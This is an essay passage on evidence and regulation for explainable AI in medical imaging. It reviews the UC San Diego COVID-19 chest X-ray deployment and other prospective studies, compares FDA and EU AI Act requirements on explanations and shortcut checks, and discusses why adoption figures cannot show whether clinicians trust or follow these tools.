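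Only 4 of the 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* tested a system prospectively with patients in clinical care. The review identifies one of these as the only real-time deployment. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received a network's predictions on chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the review, the network was accurate and came with Grad-CAM heat maps, but the physicians did not change their diagnostic decisions.

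*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes how the University of California, San Diego put an existing pneumonia algorithm into its emergency department during the first wave of COVID-19. The software analysed 1,855 of the 1,960 chest X-rays taken during the study, and the researchers surveyed physicians about 202 of them. 86% of respondents agreed that the tool was easy to use in their workflow, and 20% reported that it had affected their clinical decisions.

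A physician's report of being influenced is weaker evidence than a recorded change of diagnosis. The researchers set out to describe physicians' first experiences with the algorithm, not to compare decisions with and without it. So the study can't establish how much the algorithm changed diagnoses, but it also doesn't support the claim that the algorithm changed none.

The heat maps were probably location marks, as defined in the table above, rather than post hoc explanations like Grad-CAM. Ridley's *AI could help triage, monitor COVID-19 patients* describes the San Diego group's algorithm as laying a probability map for pneumonia over the X-ray. Such a map shows the network's estimate of how likely pneumonia is at each location. The deployment therefore provides little evidence about whether physicians respond to explanations.

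UC San Diego Health's experience shows how quickly a hospital can adopt a network when it has a pressing reason. By April 2020, it reported that its physicians had used the network on more than 2,000 images in a clinical research study (UC San Diego Health, 2020). In one case, the network flagged early pneumonia in an emergency patient who had no COVID-19 symptoms and had come in for an X-ray for other reasons. A single success like this does not measure the network's benefit.

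The review's other prospective studies are more favourable to explanations. Bashir and colleagues asked 46 clinicians at six hospitals to assess a system for fetal growth scans that explained its output through anatomical landmarks and image quality. The clinicians found these explanations useful in about three quarters of cases. In a study at three centres, Liu and colleagues reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries with an explainable system. As the review reports them, neither result separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

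### What US regulators ask for

US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Imaging networks can't qualify for this exemption. Aktas and colleagues point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* that it excludes software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image. A company must take its chest X-ray network through the FDA even if it adds a perfect explanation, and it can apply for clearance without one. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to make the reasoning of some other kinds of software reviewable, but not that of diagnostic networks.

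The FDA has published non-binding principles on what users of those networks should know. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* lists two sets, one on good machine-learning practice from October 2021 and one on transparency from June 2024. The agency wrote both with its Canadian and British counterparts. The agencies encourage companies to tell users about a device's intended use, performance in different groups of patients, training data, limitations and monitoring after release. They also mention the model's logic, but only when that information is available.

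This is mostly information about the device as a whole, which many clinicians in the surveys also wanted. A company could follow the principles closely without explaining individual predictions.

The binding rules for triage software come closer to a check for shortcuts. Companies must summarise their test results separately for relevant confounders, such as disease stage and imaging equipment, and warn users about situations in which the device may fail. Separate results could have exposed the tag network from the earlier example without an explanation method. Its overall sensitivity was 80%, but if every tagged image came from the ward's portable scanner and every other image from the main scanner, the results would show 100% on the portable scanner and 0% on the main one.

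The rule works only for confounders that the company thinks of and has recorded. If technicians added the tags by hand on the same scanner, the breakdown by equipment would look normal. The regulation does not require companies to cover the lungs in images, add artifacts to images or search for unknown shortcuts.

The FDA is still working out how to regulate newer systems. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). Regulators will have to decide how to treat written rationales, which may read well without reflecting how the system reached its answer.

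### What European regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and classifies many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. Companies will have to make these systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions that cover performance, limitations and human oversight.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. A company might use explanations to help meet these duties, but the Act does not prescribe heat maps or any other method. Article 13 requires information on the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

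The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but Aktas and colleagues note that this right does not apply to medical devices. They also do not read the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, as giving patients a general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires companies to examine their training and test data for biases that could affect people's health and safety. A hospital tag that appears mostly on images of diseased patients could count as such a bias. But a company could meet this requirement without testing whether the finished network relies on the tag.

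None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. An amending EU regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, imaging networks in Europe remain subject to the existing medical device rules.

| Requirement as of late 2026 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of each prediction | No | No, and the AI Act will not add one for medical devices |
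| Information on performance and limitations | Yes, in device rules and non-binding principles | Yes, in device rules, with more under the AI Act from August 2028 |
| Check for shortcuts | Results by known confounders for some types of device | Examination of data for bias from August 2028 |

Regulators in Europe and North America ask mainly for documentation and for conditions under which a person can supervise a diagnostic system. The systematic review of explanation methods states that regulatory frameworks increasingly mandate explainability, but that is too strong if explainability means giving clinicians a reason for each diagnosis.

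A stricter rule would be hard to enforce now because there is no accepted standard for a good explanation. Aktas and colleagues cite a review of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, but only one formally measured their quality. If regulators required only a heat map, a company could comply with one that highlights the lungs regardless of which parts of the image the network used.

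### What adoption figures can't show

Some clinicians have adopted diagnostic networks without being able to see the reasoning. Companies sell triage tools that by definition don't mark the image, and Swedish radiologists screened tens of thousands of women with scores and location marks. Explanations that clinicians found convincing might still have led more hospitals to buy these products, or to use them more.

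A hospital's purchasing decisions also do not show whether its clinicians trust a tool. Hospital managers, IT departments and screening authorities often choose the software that clinicians use, and their reasons may have little to do with how the network reaches its conclusions. Milch and Lee (2025), in *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, list better cancer detection, fewer recalls and a smoother workflow as the aims of using AI to read mammograms.

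Even adoption figures depend on what researchers count as use. In the San Diego emergency department, the software analysed 95% of the chest X-rays, but only a fifth of the surveyed physicians said it affected their decisions. A national survey could count that department as an adopter, along with the two departments in Lebovitz's study that disregarded their tools' results.

High use could also be a warning sign. If radiologists almost always followed a network that relied on a shortcut, their hospital's adoption statistics would still look good. To find out whether explanations affect real use, hospitals could turn them on in randomly chosen departments and off in the others. They would need to record how often clinicians open the network's output, how often they follow it, and whether it was right.
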